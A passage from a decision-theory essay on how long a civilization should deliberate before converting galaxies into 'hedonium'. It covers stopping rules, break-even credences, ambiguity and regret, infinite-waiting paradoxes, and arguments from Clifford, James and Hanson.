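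Gonçalves also finds that abler people make better decisions on every problem. They decide faster than less able people on simple problems but more slowly on very complex ones, because more thought is worthwhile for them. A civilization wiser than ours might therefore be right to spend longer deliberating about hedonium than we should.

### Haven't people been wrong about this before?

One objection to giving up is that people have often been wrong to call something unknowable, as Locke was about matter. If such claims have a poor record, the failure of one more research programme shouldn't persuade anyone to abandon the hard problem.

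The record of claims that a question is unanswerable is probably less damning than it looks. People remember the claims that turned out to be wrong, but they don't count a question that is still unanswered as a success for whoever called it unanswerable. Some of these claims are also correct. For example, mathematicians have proved that nobody can square the circle with a ruler and compass. A comparable proof about consciousness would reduce *s* to zero and end the inquiry at once.

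The objection still gives her a reason to start with a higher *s*. With λ at 0.001, starting at 0.9 instead of 0.5 adds about 2,200 years to the longest inquiry for each loss rate in the first table up to 2 in 10,000. At 1 in 10,000, she would continue for 3,300 years instead of 1,100. Even starting at 0.99 would justify only about 5,700 years at that loss rate. A pessimist who started at 0.1 would commit immediately.

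Past mistakes also suggest that λ may be low, since a solvable question can look hopeless for centuries until someone finds a new instrument or concept. A low λ makes the lack of an answer weaker evidence that the question is insoluble, which supports the objection, but it also makes an answer less likely in any given year. At a loss rate of one in a billion, reducing λ from 0.001 to 0.0001 extends the longest she should inquire from 12,900 years to 106,000. At one in 10,000, the same reduction means that she shouldn't inquire at all. The objection therefore supports patience when the loss rate is low, but may support giving up when it is high.

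Mathematical conjectures provide some evidence of how quickly people answer hard theoretical questions. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal collected notable conjectures from Wikipedia and recorded when each was proposed and when, if ever, it was resolved. In data up to 2020, the share still open fell roughly exponentially, with a half-life of 117 years. This implies a λ of about 0.006, or an average wait of 170 years. At that rate, she should give up after about 2,500 years if waiting loses one part in a billion a year, and after about 530 years if it loses one in 10,000.

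The exponential curve fits the assumption of a constant λ and shows no sign of levelling off, as it would if many of the conjectures were impossible to resolve. But Bergal warns that the sample may be biased, because people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone has solved it. Famous conjectures may also be unusually hard. More fundamentally, mathematicians know what a proof looks like, while nobody knows what would count as proof that a machine feels pleasure. It would be safer to assume a lower λ for consciousness.

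She may not know even roughly what λ is. In an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt considers problems whose difficulty people can't estimate to within a factor of ten. He suggests treating each doubling of total effort as about equally likely to bring success. The chance that one more unit of effort will succeed is then roughly inversely proportional to the effort already made. He notes that one version of this model implies that every problem is solvable, although some will turn out not to be.

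Adding solvability to that version fixes the omission. Suppose people have put in 100 years of steady work, *s* is now 0.5, and a solvable question has an even chance of being solved before total effort doubles. At a loss rate of one in a billion, she should continue for about 200,000 years, far longer than the 12,900 years in the first table, because long periods without an answer are normal for problems of unknown difficulty. At one in 10,000, she should continue for only about 480 years, because progress becomes less likely as the work goes on.

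Research can also speed up suddenly. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that many mathematicians see AI models' recent advances as a phase transition in their abilities. On August 1, OpenAI announced that its then-unreleased model Astra had made ten more mathematical advances, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. A half-life based on data up to 2020 may already be out of date for mathematics. It is much less clear whether the same methods would help with consciousness, because a faster reasoner would still lack evidence about which machines feel anything.

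The prospect of faster research can justify waiting even when the stopping condition favours committing now, since looking one moment ahead is safe only if λ won't rise. Suppose she loses 5 parts in 10,000 a year and λ is 0.001. At today's λ, she should commit at once. If she knew that λ would rise tenfold in a century, she should keep going, because that plan would be worth about 0.526 instead of 0.5. If the speed-up were uncertain, and she would commit after a century without it, waiting would be justified only if she thought its chance was above about 36 per cent.

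## How confident must one be before converting?

Once further research is not worth waiting for, she has to commit, and she should convert only if her credence is above the break-even credence. The payoffs in the running example make the break-even credence 0.5, but other payoffs can put it almost anywhere.

Let conversion be worth 1 if the theory is true, and let the alternative use be worth *v* either way. If failed hedonium feels nothing, conversion has an expected value of *p*, so the break-even credence is simply *v*. If failed hedonium suffers, let its value be −*h*. Conversion then has an expected value of *p* − (1 − *p*)*h*, which equals *v* when

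*p* = (*v* + *h*) / (1 + *h*).

Suppose *v* is 0.5. If failure would be as bad as success would be good (*h* = 1), the break-even credence is 0.75. If failure would be nine times as bad (*h* = 9), the break-even credence is 0.95. The table gives the break-even credence for these and other illustrative payoffs.

| Badness of failure (*h*) | Alternative worth 0.001 | Alternative worth 0.5 | Alternative worth 0.9 |
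|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 50% | 90% |
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 4 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 9 | 90% | 95% | 99% |

*h* should be an average over all the ways the design could fail, and most of them might produce no feeling at all. If one failure in ten produced suffering as intense as the intended pleasure, and the rest produced nothing, *h* would be 0.1 and the break-even credence would be about 0.55. For the break-even credence to reach 0.95, she would have to expect much more suffering than that, or think suffering counts for far more than pleasure.

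Some failures could even be good. Since *p* covers more than consciousness, hedonium that was happy but less happy than its designers intended would count as a failure. If failures were worth 0.2 on average, *h* would be −0.2 and the break-even credence would fall to 0.375. She would then convert at her credence of 0.4, which reverses the conclusion of the running example.

### What if success would be worth far more?

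A hedonist who accepts Shulman's orders of magnitude might think successful conversion would be worth 1,000 times as much as the alternative use. Then *v* is 0.001, and if failure is harmless, she should convert at any credence above 0.1 per cent.

She would also have little reason to keep studying the theory. At a credence of 0.4 she would convert, for an expected value of 0.4. A certain answer would help only if the theory were false, because she could then switch to the alternative use. That adds 0.6 × 0.001, or 0.0006, to the expected value. In the first example of the solvability model, a loss rate of one part in 100,000 a year justified 3,700 years of inquiry. At the same loss rate but with these payoffs, she shouldn't begin. At one part in a billion a year, she should still inquire for about 7,300 years, because waiting would lose less than she could expect to gain.

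Enormous stakes make inquiry pointless only for someone who is sure that failed hedonium would be harmless. If it might suffer, and *h* is 1, the break-even credence rises from 0.1 per cent to about 50 per cent, however little the alternative use is worth by comparison. At a credence of 0.4, conversion has an expected value of −0.2, so she would choose the alternative use and get 0.001. A certain answer would then be worth about 0.4, which is nearly all the value she could expect to get.

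A rival theory can also make inquiry valuable. Suppose she gives a credence of 0.4 to a theory on which one design of hedonium would work, and 0.2 to another theory that calls for a different design. Each design fails harmlessly unless its own theory is true, and there is a 0.4 chance that neither is. If she had to choose today, she would build the first design, with an expected value of 0.4. If she could first learn which theory was true, she would build the right design with probability 0.6, raising the expected value to about 0.6. Almost all of the gain comes from cases in which the second theory is true and she would otherwise have filled the galaxy with the first design.

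For someone with these views about value, the useful question is therefore which design to build, and she can answer it without settling whether to convert. She may also be able to make the answer matter less by building a single design that meets the requirements of both theories. Such a design would probably yield less pleasure per joule. If it yielded 80 per cent as much, its expected value would be 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48, which is better than gambling on the first design. Knowing which specialized design was right would then be worth about 0.12 to her instead of 0.2. Dividing the galaxy between the two specialized designs would lower the expected value, as splitting the resources did in the running example.

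### Should a tiny probability decide?

By Bostrom's figures, a supercluster could hold 10¹⁵ times as many simulated minds as biological people. Someone who valued all these minds equally, and thought failure harmless, would convert if they put the chance of success at just over one in 10¹⁵. Many people would take this as a sign that the reasoning is flawed.

MacAskill and colleagues call the problem fanaticism. In their example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is almost certain that he should, but he gives 1 per cent credence to a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong, which is enough to make the expected value of lying infinitely bad. He can't avoid this by giving the theory zero credence, because then no evidence could ever change his mind. He also can't simply accept the result, because he should give some credence to a view on which letting the ten people die is infinitely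 wrong, and with infinities on both sides the expected values are undefined.

The usual remedy is to limit how good or bad an outcome can be. MacAskill and colleagues object that this makes decisions depend oddly on the past and leads to bizarre advice when someone is close to the limit. They think nobody has found a wholly satisfactory solution, and point out that the same problem arises with ordinary factual uncertainty.

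Because the value of hedonium would be finite, the expected value of conversion is at least defined. But when the credence in success is one in 10¹⁵, the expected value depends on other chances that are just as small. If there were also a one in 10¹⁴ chance that the hedonium would suffer as intensely as it was meant to enjoy itself, conversion would be a terrible choice, and nobody can tell which of two such chances is larger. Someone who accepts expected value therefore still has good reason to ignore a break-even credence of one in 10¹⁵. Someone whose credence is 0.4, or even 0.01, can't dismiss conversion as fanatical on these grounds.

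The 0.1 per cent threshold for a ratio of 1,000 to 1 also assumes that good human lives are worth the same whether or not the theory is true. MacAskill and colleagues describe two ways of coming to believe that the welfare of humans and other animals matters equally. One can decide that animals matter much more than one thought, or that people matter much less. The ratio is the same either way, but the stakes are very different. Similarly, she might suppose that, if the theory is true, good human lives are worth what she always thought and hedonium is worth 1,000 times more. Or she might suppose that hedonium is worth what she thought the best human future was worth, and that human lives are worth only a thousandth of that. The alternative use is then worth 1 if the theory is false and 0.001 if it is true, so the break-even credence is just over 50 per cent. The first supposition seems better,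 since finding out that a machine feels bliss would not make anyone's life feel worse to live.

### Should she insist on 90 per cent?

A civilization that distrusts such calculations might refuse to convert until it is 90 or 95 per cent confident. If the alternative use is worth 0.5, these thresholds are correct when *h* is 4 and 9 respectively. If failure is harmless, they are much too high, because at a credence of 0.85 the civilization would be giving up an option worth 0.85 for one worth 0.5.

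A high threshold gives some protection against overconfidence. If people who report 90 per cent confidence on questions like this are right only 75 per cent of the time, requiring 90 per cent confidence would be a sensible way to ensure a 75 per cent chance of being right, which is the break-even credence when *h* is 1. But Koch's point about calibration implies that nobody can measure how overconfident people are about machine consciousness.

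She is also unlikely to reach such a threshold, however good the research is. If her credence starts at 0.4, her possible future credences must average 0.4, so the chance that she ever reaches 0.9 is at most 0.4/0.9, or 44 per cent, and the chance that she ever reaches 0.95 is at most 42 per cent.

If the learning ceiling is below the threshold, her credence will never reach the threshold. In the earlier illustration, all possible research would leave her credence at either 60 or 20 per cent. Suppose her rule is to convert at 90 per cent, take the alternative use at 10 per cent, and otherwise keep inquiring. She would then inquire for ever, although nobody had chosen indefinite deferral. If she instead allowed herself to take the alternative use at any credence below 90 per cent, she would avoid the endless wait, but she would have rejected conversion in advance, and any time she spent on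 research would be wasted.

A high threshold for converting makes more sense while there is still a good chance of learning something. In the breakthrough model, with *h* at 0, λ at 0.1 and a loss of 0.01 per unit of time, she should convert without proof only above a credence of about 0.66, although the break-even credence is 0.5. If *h* is 1, the threshold rises to about 0.91 and the break-even credence to 0.75. At a credence of 0.85, she would then convert if she had to choose immediately, but looking for a proof first is better because a mistake would be so bad. If research were slower, with λ below about 0.027, looking for a proof would not be worthwhile at any credence, and her threshold would fall from 0.91 to 0.75.

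### Letting the threshold fall

This suggests a confidence threshold that falls as the chance of learning more shrinks. *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2018) shows when such a threshold is optimal. In its model, someone chooses between two options while receiving a steady stream of noisy evidence, and loses a fixed amount per unit of time spent watching it.

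If she knows exactly how much better the better option is, and is unsure only which one it is, she should require the same confidence after a thousand hours of deliberation as after one. She knows that one option is clearly better, so if the evidence still leans neither way after a long time, that must be due to noise. She is then back where she started and has the same reason to continue.

The result is different if she doesn't know how large the gap between the options is. She should then stop when one option's expected value exceeds the other's by a large enough margin, and the margin she requires shrinks steadily toward zero. One reason is that as evidence accumulates, each new piece changes her mind less. The other is that if neither option is clearly ahead after a long time, they are probably about equally good, so a mistake would matter little. Fudenberg and colleagues add that the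 stopping rule depends on how uncertain she is at the start. They would expect someone to spend longer choosing between two houses than between two lunches, even if the gap in value were the same.

Of these reasons for lowering the threshold, only the slowing of learning applies to hedonium. A long stalemate about consciousness does not suggest that the options are nearly equal in value. In the running example, conversion is worth either twice as much as the alternative use or nothing, no matter how long people have argued.

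That may be enough. Fudenberg and colleagues discuss earlier work on someone who knows the gap between the options but not how informative her evidence is. Her threshold also falls toward the point of indifference, because a long run of inconclusive evidence suggests that she won't learn much more, though they expect it to fall more slowly. Someone deciding whether to convert is in a much more similar position, since nobody knows how much studying brains can reveal about machines.

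When the shrinking lead in expected value reaches zero, her threshold for conversion has fallen to the break-even credence, which is 0.5 in the running example and 0.75 if *h* is 1. It never falls below that, so a falling threshold never justifies converting when the alternative use looks better. It only stops her from asking for more certainty than she has any prospect of getting.

How the threshold changes also depends on the loss from waiting. *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2015), an earlier version of the article, notes that a fixed deadline makes the threshold fall even if each moment of waiting loses the same amount. If the loss from each further moment shrinks quickly enough, the threshold may rise instead. Any stopping rule could be justified by some pattern of losses, so the claim that thresholds should fall means little without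 an estimate of future losses from waiting.

The model also explains why people in many laboratory experiments are more often right when they decide quickly. They can settle easy questions fast, so their slow decisions tend to be about hard ones. If the people deciding about hedonium began with reasonable beliefs, a verdict reached after 10,000 years would probably be less reliable than one reached after 100. The long inquiry may still have been worthwhile, but its length is not evidence that the verdict is right.

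### Protecting minds and creating them

Philosophers have proposed much lower thresholds for the related decision of whether to protect a possible mind. Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue that people should give an AI system some moral consideration if it has at least a one in a thousand chance of being sentient. Jonathan Birch prefers not to set a number, and thinks people should take precautions in proportion to the risk once the evidence makes sentience a realistic possibility. One might wonder why a one in a thousand chance would be enough to justify protecting a mind but not creating one.

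The difference lies in the loss a mistake would cause. Suppose a precaution sacrifices an amount *k* of value and prevents a harm of size *H* if the system is sentient. It is worth taking when the probability of sentience is greater than *k*/*H*. If the sacrifice involved in being kind to a machine is a thousandth as large as the suffering it might prevent, the threshold is 0.1 per cent. Conversion gives up the whole of the alternative use, which in the running example is worth half of what success would bring, so the threshold is 50 per cent. The hedonist who values success at 1,000 times the alternative also arrives at 0.1 per cent, but her threshold follows from her view of the payoffs and gets no support from the case for protecting existing minds.

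People can also withdraw a precaution if they later find that the system feels nothing, but they can't undo conversion. A sentient machine may suffer if nobody protects it, whereas hedonium can't suffer from never being built. Someone who thinks there are strong reasons to create happy minds will give that last difference less weight, but she still has to count what conversion would use up.

Low protective thresholds may count against conversion. A one in a thousand chance that a design would produce minds that suffer is reason to examine it carefully before building even one. A probability that small can justify caution while being far too low to justify committing a galaxy.

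### Acting on a range of probabilities

To use any of these thresholds, she needs a credence to compare with it. But if, as McClelland argues, the evidence warrants no particular level of confidence, her 0.4 may be little more than a guess. It might be more honest to say that the probability is between 0.2 and 0.7. Decision theorists call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity, and represent it as a set of probabilities.

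A cautious person can still choose by comparing worst cases. She finds the lowest expected value of each option across the probabilities in her set, then picks the option whose lowest value is highest. With a range of 0.2 to 0.7, conversion has a lowest expected value of 0.2 and the alternative use is worth 0.5, so she takes the alternative use. She would convert only if the lowest probability in her range were above the break-even credence. If failure might mean suffering and *h* were 1, that lowest probability would have to be above 0.75.

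Auster and colleagues add this kind of caution to the breakthrough model, in which proof can arrive only if the theory is true. Their decision maker updates every probability in her range by Bayes' theorem and always acts on the worst one. Their main finding is that she may search much too long or give up much too soon. Both results require the alternative use to be worth more when the theory is false than when it is true. They show that otherwise she behaves exactly like someone who holds only the probability in her range that makes the bad state most likely.

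In the running example the condition fails, because the alternative use is worth 0.5 whether or not the theory is true. The bad state is the one in which the theory is false, so she should act on the lowest credence in her range. With a single credence of 0.4, she would search for up to 9.8 units of time, as before. With a range of 0.3 to 0.5, she would act as if her credence were 0.3 and give up after 5.4 units. With a range of 0.2 to 0.7, or even 0 to 1, she would take the alternative use at once. In this example, ambiguity shortens inquiry and favours the alternative use without making her indecisive.

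### Fear of regret

The other results return if she is cautious about regret, meaning the gap between what she gets and the best she could have had. If she takes the alternative use, her regret is 0.5 if the theory is true and zero if it is false. If she converts, these are reversed. Focusing on regret doesn't change what someone with a single credence would choose, since Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, minimizing expected regret and maximizing expected value lead to the same choices. But it matters a lot for someone with a range of probabilities, because the alternative use now does better when the theory is false than when it is true, as Auster and colleagues' results require.

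If her range is again 0.3 to 0.5, then under their solution with these payoffs she now acts on the highest credence in it and searches for up to 13.9 units of time. She most fears giving up on a true theory, and within her range this is most likely at a probability of 0.5. She therefore keeps searching well after someone with a credence of 0.4 would have stopped. Two equally cautious people with the same range and the same evidence could stop after 5.4 and 13.9 units, because the first fears a bad outcome and the second fears regret.

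With a wider range, her worst case changes during the search. If the range is 0.2 to 0.7, she mainly fears early on that the theory is false and the search is a waste of time. Later, when she is about to give up, she mainly fears that the theory is true. She can foresee at the start that her later self will keep searching longer than now seems wise. If she could bind her later self, she would plan to stop after about 17 units. Since she can't, the search could last 22, and she may prefer to quit early to prevent that.

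In Auster and colleagues' solution, she decides partly by chance whether to quit early. During about the first five units, she stops with a probability of between 3 and 4 per cent per unit, or about 17 per cent in all. If she is still searching after that, she continues until a proof arrives or another 17 units have passed. If she were certain to continue, the worst case would be that the theory is false, and if she were certain to stop, it would be that the theory is true. Randomizing with the right probabilities protects her against both, because she can expect to do equally well whether the theory is true or false, so no probability in her range is worse for her than any other.

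It is hard to imagine a civilization deciding the future of a galaxy by lot, and the argument for doing so is fragile. Auster and colleagues acknowledge that randomizing helps only if the decision-maker assesses the worst case before she knows the result. If she assesses it afterwards, she faces one definite course of action, and randomizing no longer protects her. They find that she still stops early in that case, at least when ambiguity is large. She then stops at one particular point, although she would be willing to search just before and just after it.

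### When ambiguity makes learning pointless

The economists Epstein and Ji (2019), in *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency*, object to recommending this kind of behaviour. They see no reason to advise someone to adopt a standard that will make her abandon her plans, and then to plan around those changes of mind. They avoid the conflict by adding probabilities to her set, so that she considers every combination of worst cases that could arise along the way. A plan that is best at the start then remains best later, unless something happens that she had not thought possible.

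They test the approach on a choice between two urns. The first contains equal numbers of red and blue balls. The second contains more of one colour by a fixed amount, but nobody knows which colour. She can bet on the first urn, on red from the second or on blue from the second. Before choosing, she can pay to watch a noisy signal about which colour is more common in the second urn.

If the ambiguity is large enough, no amount of watching the signal is worthwhile, and she should bet on the known urn immediately. Even a little ambiguity can be enough. In the paper's numerical example, the second urn is either 37.5 or 62.5 per cent red. If she thinks the probability that it leans toward red is between 0.48 and 0.52, she should watch the signal, for about 0.6 units of time on average. If the range is 0.475 to 0.525, she should not watch at all. Below the threshold at which she should stop watching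 altogether, more ambiguity makes her watch for longer, because in her worst case the signal is less informative and she needs more evidence to overcome her caution.

With the urns, she can bet on either colour, but no option in the running example is worth more if the theory is false. The urns are more like the choice between rival designs. If one of two theories had to be true, choosing a design would be like choosing a colour, and the alternative use would be like the known urn. A cautious civilization that became slightly less sure how to weigh the two theories might then drop its research and take the alternative use at once.

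Epstein and Ji also consider someone who has a range of credences and must accept one of two hypotheses, with no safe option. Her range can be represented as a panel of experts, each with a single credence from that range. If all the experts would stop and accept the same hypothesis, she should too. If all of them would continue, she may still be right to stop, because she doubts the value of the evidence more than any of them does.

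This is a coherent form of caution, but it depends heavily on where the range begins and ends. In the urn example, moving each end by half a percentage point changes the answer from doing some research to doing none. Someone who can't justify a single credence about hedonium can hardly say whether her range starts at 0.48 or 0.475.

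## Can it be right to wait for ever?

Someone who can't tell which side of a threshold she is on may decide to wait another year to learn a little more. That decision may be sensible each time, but if she makes it every year, she never commits to anything.

Suppose that stopping in year *n* is worth *n*/(*n* + 1), and that never stopping is worth nothing. Stopping is then worth 0.5 in year 1, 0.9 in year 9 and 0.99 in year 99. Stopping a year later is always worth more, so there is no best year to stop. But someone who always waits another year never stops, and so gets nothing.

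The solvability model has the same problem if waiting loses nothing. As before, the chance that the question has an answer is 0.5, and if it has one, finding it takes 1,000 years on average. She gets 0.5 if she commits without an answer and can expect 0.7 if she commits with one.

| Longest she is prepared to wait | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.500 |
| 1,000 years | 0.563 |
| 3,000 years | 0.595 |
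| 10,000 years | just under 0.600 |
| For ever | 0.350 |

Raising the limit always helps a little, but removing it is disastrous, because half the time there is no answer and she never commits. Waiting for the answer, however long it takes, is worse than committing today unless she is more than about 71 per cent sure that the question is solvable.

Even a tiny annual loss gives the first example a best stopping time. If each year destroys a billionth of the value, stopping in year *n* is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) × (1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ. One more year multiplies the first factor by 1 + 1/(*n*(*n* + 2)) and the second by 1 − 10⁻⁹. Another year of waiting is therefore worthwhile until *n*(*n* + 2) reaches about a billion, after about 31,600 years. For a small annual loss δ, the best time in years is roughly the square root of 1/δ. If the payoff rose from 0.5 toward 0.7 in the same way, as it might in the running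 example, the best time with a loss of a billionth a year would be about 16,900 years.

She doesn't have to find the exact year. At this loss rate, she would get about 99.9 per cent of the most she could have had whether she stopped after 1,000 years or after a million. The main danger is that she ignores a yearly loss of one part in a billion because nobody would notice it, and goes on waiting long after the benefit of another year has shrunk below that loss.

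### Wine, charity and Satan's apple

In 1983, the philosopher John Pollock posed the problem as a puzzle about wine, quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013). A fine wine normally improves for a while and then goes bad, but EverBetter Wine improves for ever. When should one drink it?

*When to Terminate a Charitable Trust?* (Landesman, 1995) raised the same difficulty for altruists who want to do as much good as possible. As Clark (2012) describes the case in *Paradoxes from A to Z*, a trust invests money to fight famine and poverty, and the fund grows somewhat faster than those problems do. If the world lasts for ever, a later payout would always help more people, but a trust that never pays out helps nobody.

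Clark proposes satisficing, or settling for something good enough. He would let the trust run past the first acceptable date, because there is a better time to stop, when the fund is large enough to end famine and poverty altogether. For hedonium, the corresponding time would be when a conclusive answer arrives. Someone still waiting for that answer has no such stopping point and must decide for herself what is good enough.

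Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, makes this more precise by allowing any choice whose value is within a tiny margin of the limit. In the first example, the limit is 1, so someone content to come within 0.001 of it could stop in year 999 or any later year. The margin is arbitrary, but she would lose at most 0.001 by stopping then. This method fails if the value grows without limit. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) say in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* that in such cases there is no single answer to what one should do, and one can only rank the choices. If God offered someone any finite lifespan she liked, and every year were worth as much as the last, asking for more years would always be better.

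Even after choosing a stopping time, a person may have trouble keeping to it. Arntzenius and colleagues study this problem with a story about Eve. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to her one by one, faster and faster, so that within an hour she has decided about all of them. She can safely take any finite number, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden, and she cares more about staying than about any amount of apple. Taking a given piece gives her more apple, whatever she does about the others, and can't change whether she takes finitely or infinitely many.

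If Eve can irrevocably bind herself at the start to take a million pieces and no more, she will keep her place in the Garden. This doesn't settle which number she should choose, since two million would have been better still. Merely resolving to stop at a million won't protect her, because after the millionth piece she will have the same reason to take another. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if she can't bind herself, and believes that no choice affects her later ones, she is rationally required to take every piece, and so loses the Garden. They attribute the loss to her inability to bind herself rather than to a fault in her reasoning.

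Meacham rejects this excuse. In his version, the whole apple is worth 1 and expulsion is worth −10, so Eve knowingly makes herself 9 units worse off than if she had refused every piece. He argues that this result counts against a theory of rational choice even if it arises only for people who can't bind themselves. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* adds that people in Eve's position are vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that each look worthwhile but together leave them poorer, although nothing is obviously wrong with their preferences.

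Endless waiting is easier to escape than Satan's trap. Eve gains from the next piece whatever she does later, but another year of waiting is worthwhile only if someone eventually stops. A person who expects never to stop should therefore stop now. Suppose that, in the first example, this person will either stop next year or never stop. After 9 years, she should wait only if she is more than 99 per cent sure that she will stop next year. After 99 years, she would have to be more than 99.99 per cent sure, because another year would add less and she would have more to lose.

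If waiting loses nothing, she can't predict what her successors will do by assuming that they will reason as she does. If they would never stop, she should stop now. But they would then stop for the same reason when their turn came, so she should leave stopping to them. An annual loss from waiting removes this circularity, because there is then a best year to stop, which everyone can work out.

Binding also doesn't need to be nearly as reliable here. In a footnote, Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with the point that Eve's commitment must be almost unbreakable. If she had even a one in ten million chance of giving in to each later piece, independently of the others, she would be certain to take infinitely many. For someone waiting, such lapses are a safeguard against waiting for ever. A civilization with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance each year of losing patience would be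 certain to stop eventually, after 10,000 years on average. It could wait for ever only if its patience became more and more reliable, or if its institutions always stopped the impatient from getting their way.

### Is waiting itself irreversible?

One objection to patience confuses several kinds of loss. According to this objection, waiting is irreversible too, so the person who waits can't claim to be keeping her options open any more than the person who converts.

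Every year of waiting permanently reduces the available resources, as stars burn and galaxies move out of reach. But at a loss rate of one in a billion per year, a year's delay leaves 99.9999999 per cent of the resources available for either use, and a million years' delay leaves 99.9 per cent. Conversion is also irreversible, and its loss is much larger because none of the matter it uses remains available for anything else.

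An option can also lapse suddenly. The civilization might lose the knowledge needed to build hedonium, or let so many people settle around its stars that it could no longer decently convert those stars. The timing isn't fixed, and the other option may remain. In the running example, someone about to receive a definitive answer can expect 0.7. Losing the option of conversion would reduce this to 0.5, the value of the alternative use, while losing the alternative use would reduce it to 0.4, the value of conversion.

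Waiting forever has the same result as refusing to build hedonium, because nobody ever builds any. It can be worse than refusing, since someone who rejects hedonium can go on to put the resources to the alternative use. But waiting this year and committing next year is not the same as refusing.

A value of 0 for waiting for ever may also be too low, because people can live good lives while they wait. If those lives were worth 80 per cent as much as the alternative use, waiting for ever would be worth 0.4, the same as converting today. But 80 per cent is probably too high for a civilization that lived only on starlight and left its matter untouched.

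### James and Clifford on suspending judgement

The philosopher William James thought that people sometimes can't avoid a choice by suspending judgement. In his 1896 lecture "The Will to Believe", he imagined a man who puts off proposing to a woman indefinitely because he isn't perfectly sure that she will turn out to be an angel. The man loses his chance of happiness with her as surely as if he had married someone else. James called an option "genuine" if both possibilities appeal to the person choosing, a great deal depends on the choice, and there is no way to avoid choosing. He held that when the evidence can't settle such an option, people may let their hopes and feelings decide what they believe.

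The choice about hedonium fits James's description fairly well over the whole future, since a civilization that never converts goes without whatever hedonium would have offered. It doesn't fit in any single year, because the civilization can also wait until the next one. James's hesitating man has reason to hurry, because he will grow old and the woman may marry somebody else, but a civilization that loses a billionth of its prospects each year has no such reason.

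James was answering the mathematician W. K. Clifford, who had argued in "The Ethics of Belief" (1877) that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. Clifford described a shipowner who suspects that his old ship is unsafe but talks himself out of his doubts and sends it to sea full of emigrants, and it sinks. Clifford held that the owner would have been just as guilty if it had arrived safely, because he had no right to believe the ship was safe.

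Clifford's rule is about belief, so it doesn't forbid conversion without proof that hedonium is conscious. One can act on a probability without believing more than the evidence supports. Someone with a credence of 0.6 can convert because 0.6 is better than 0.5, while admitting that she doesn't know whether it will work. Clifford himself said that people often have a duty to act on probabilities, because they can watch what happens and so get the evidence they lacked. That reason doesn't extend to conversion, because we might never learn from its results whether anyone was feeling anything, and even if we did, it would be too late to use the answer.

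James's permission would be risky here. If someone with a credence of 0.4 came to believe the theory because she hoped it was true, she would convert, and the expected value on her evidence would fall from 0.5 to 0.4. James's most persuasive examples are beliefs that help to make themselves true, as when trusting a stranger helps to make him a friend, but believing that a computer feels bliss doesn't help to make it true. His lecture is more useful for its warning that endless doubt has consequences than for its permission to believe.

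### Would people still want to stop?

A person who plans to commit in 30,000 years relies on her successors to want the same thing. Robin Hanson's 2021 essay *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* gives reasons to doubt that they would. Within a few decades, many small choices by people who influence one another add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing all such change for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson thinks that coordination would deserve to be called world government.

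He also expects that members of such a society would get used to a static world of debates about value, and that many would come to think it ideal. If ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, any small group could veto the change, and the arrangement might last for ever. A society that suppressed most change might also defeat the purpose of waiting by becoming worse at inquiry, because its members would have fewer new experiences to correct their ideas.

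Even a slow drift of this kind could matter more than the loss of galaxies. Suppose, for illustration, that each century brings a 0.1 per cent chance that people come to value waiting for its own sake and never stop. Over 31,600 years, the total chance is about 27 per cent. If permanent waiting is worth nothing, the drift adds one part in 100,000 to the annual loss rate, and the best stopping time in the first example falls from 31,600 years to about 316.

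Defenders of a long reflection can reply that people don't need constant change. For most of history and prehistory, each generation lived much as the last had. This suggests that a stable society is possible, but it also makes it more plausible that people would settle into one and never leave.

A better reply is that the restrictions could be much narrower than Hanson supposes. They might ban only changes that nobody could ever undo, and allow those that would just be very hard to reverse. It isn't always clear which changes are which, since almost anything short of extinction might be reversible with enough effort and cooperation, but conversion clearly could not be undone. Someone would still have to enforce even a ban on conversion alone, perhaps over an immense region, and an organization whose only job was to protect untouched stars could come to see keeping them untouched as the purpose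 of the whole project.

Defenders also point out that the alternative to reflection may be worse. Unrestrained competition could fill the galaxy with whatever spreads fastest, which might be something hardly anyone values. An endless debate would at least leave people alive. The strength of this reply depends on whether competition really would break out without a formal period of reflection, and on how much of the future's value lies in ordinary lives. Someone who thinks hedonium would be worth 1,000 times as much as those lives would regard an endless debate as losing nearly all of the future's potential value.

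### The case for never converting

A civilization might also decide on principle never to build hedonium. This differs from waiting for ever because the civilization would have no reason to go on studying hedonium and could proceed to the alternative use at once.

One argument for waiting for ever appeals to respect for our ignorance. Hardly anyone doubts that people can be happy, but nobody knows whether hedonium can, and it seems arrogant to stake a galaxy on a theory that no one can check. The argument assumes that this ignorance is permanent, since otherwise it supports waiting only for now. It also assumes that a known good should take priority over a probable one, even when the probable one has the higher expected value. The cautious rule of comparing worst cases gives the known good priority for anyone whose range of credences extends below the break-even point. But the argument weakens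 as the design becomes more like a living brain, and if even a small chance of failure remains, the rule can reject a design that is very likely to succeed.

Another argument relies on the difference between destroying something and failing to create it. A civilization that wrongly rejects hedonium kills no one, though some happy minds never exist, whereas one that wrongly converts an inhabited world destroys people's homes or lives for nothing. This is a strong reason to keep conversion away from anything living. Unless lifeless matter has value in itself, the argument is much weaker for an empty galaxy, where conversion destroys nothing else.

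Now suppose that benefits from creating new minds count for only half as much as other benefits. Successful conversion is then worth 0.5. If the alternative use also creates new people, its value falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the break-even credence is still 0.5. If the alternative use instead benefits people who will exist anyway, its value stays at 0.5, and conversion can at best equal it. But existing people could probably use only a minute part of a galaxy, so this reasoning doesn't settle what to do with the rest.

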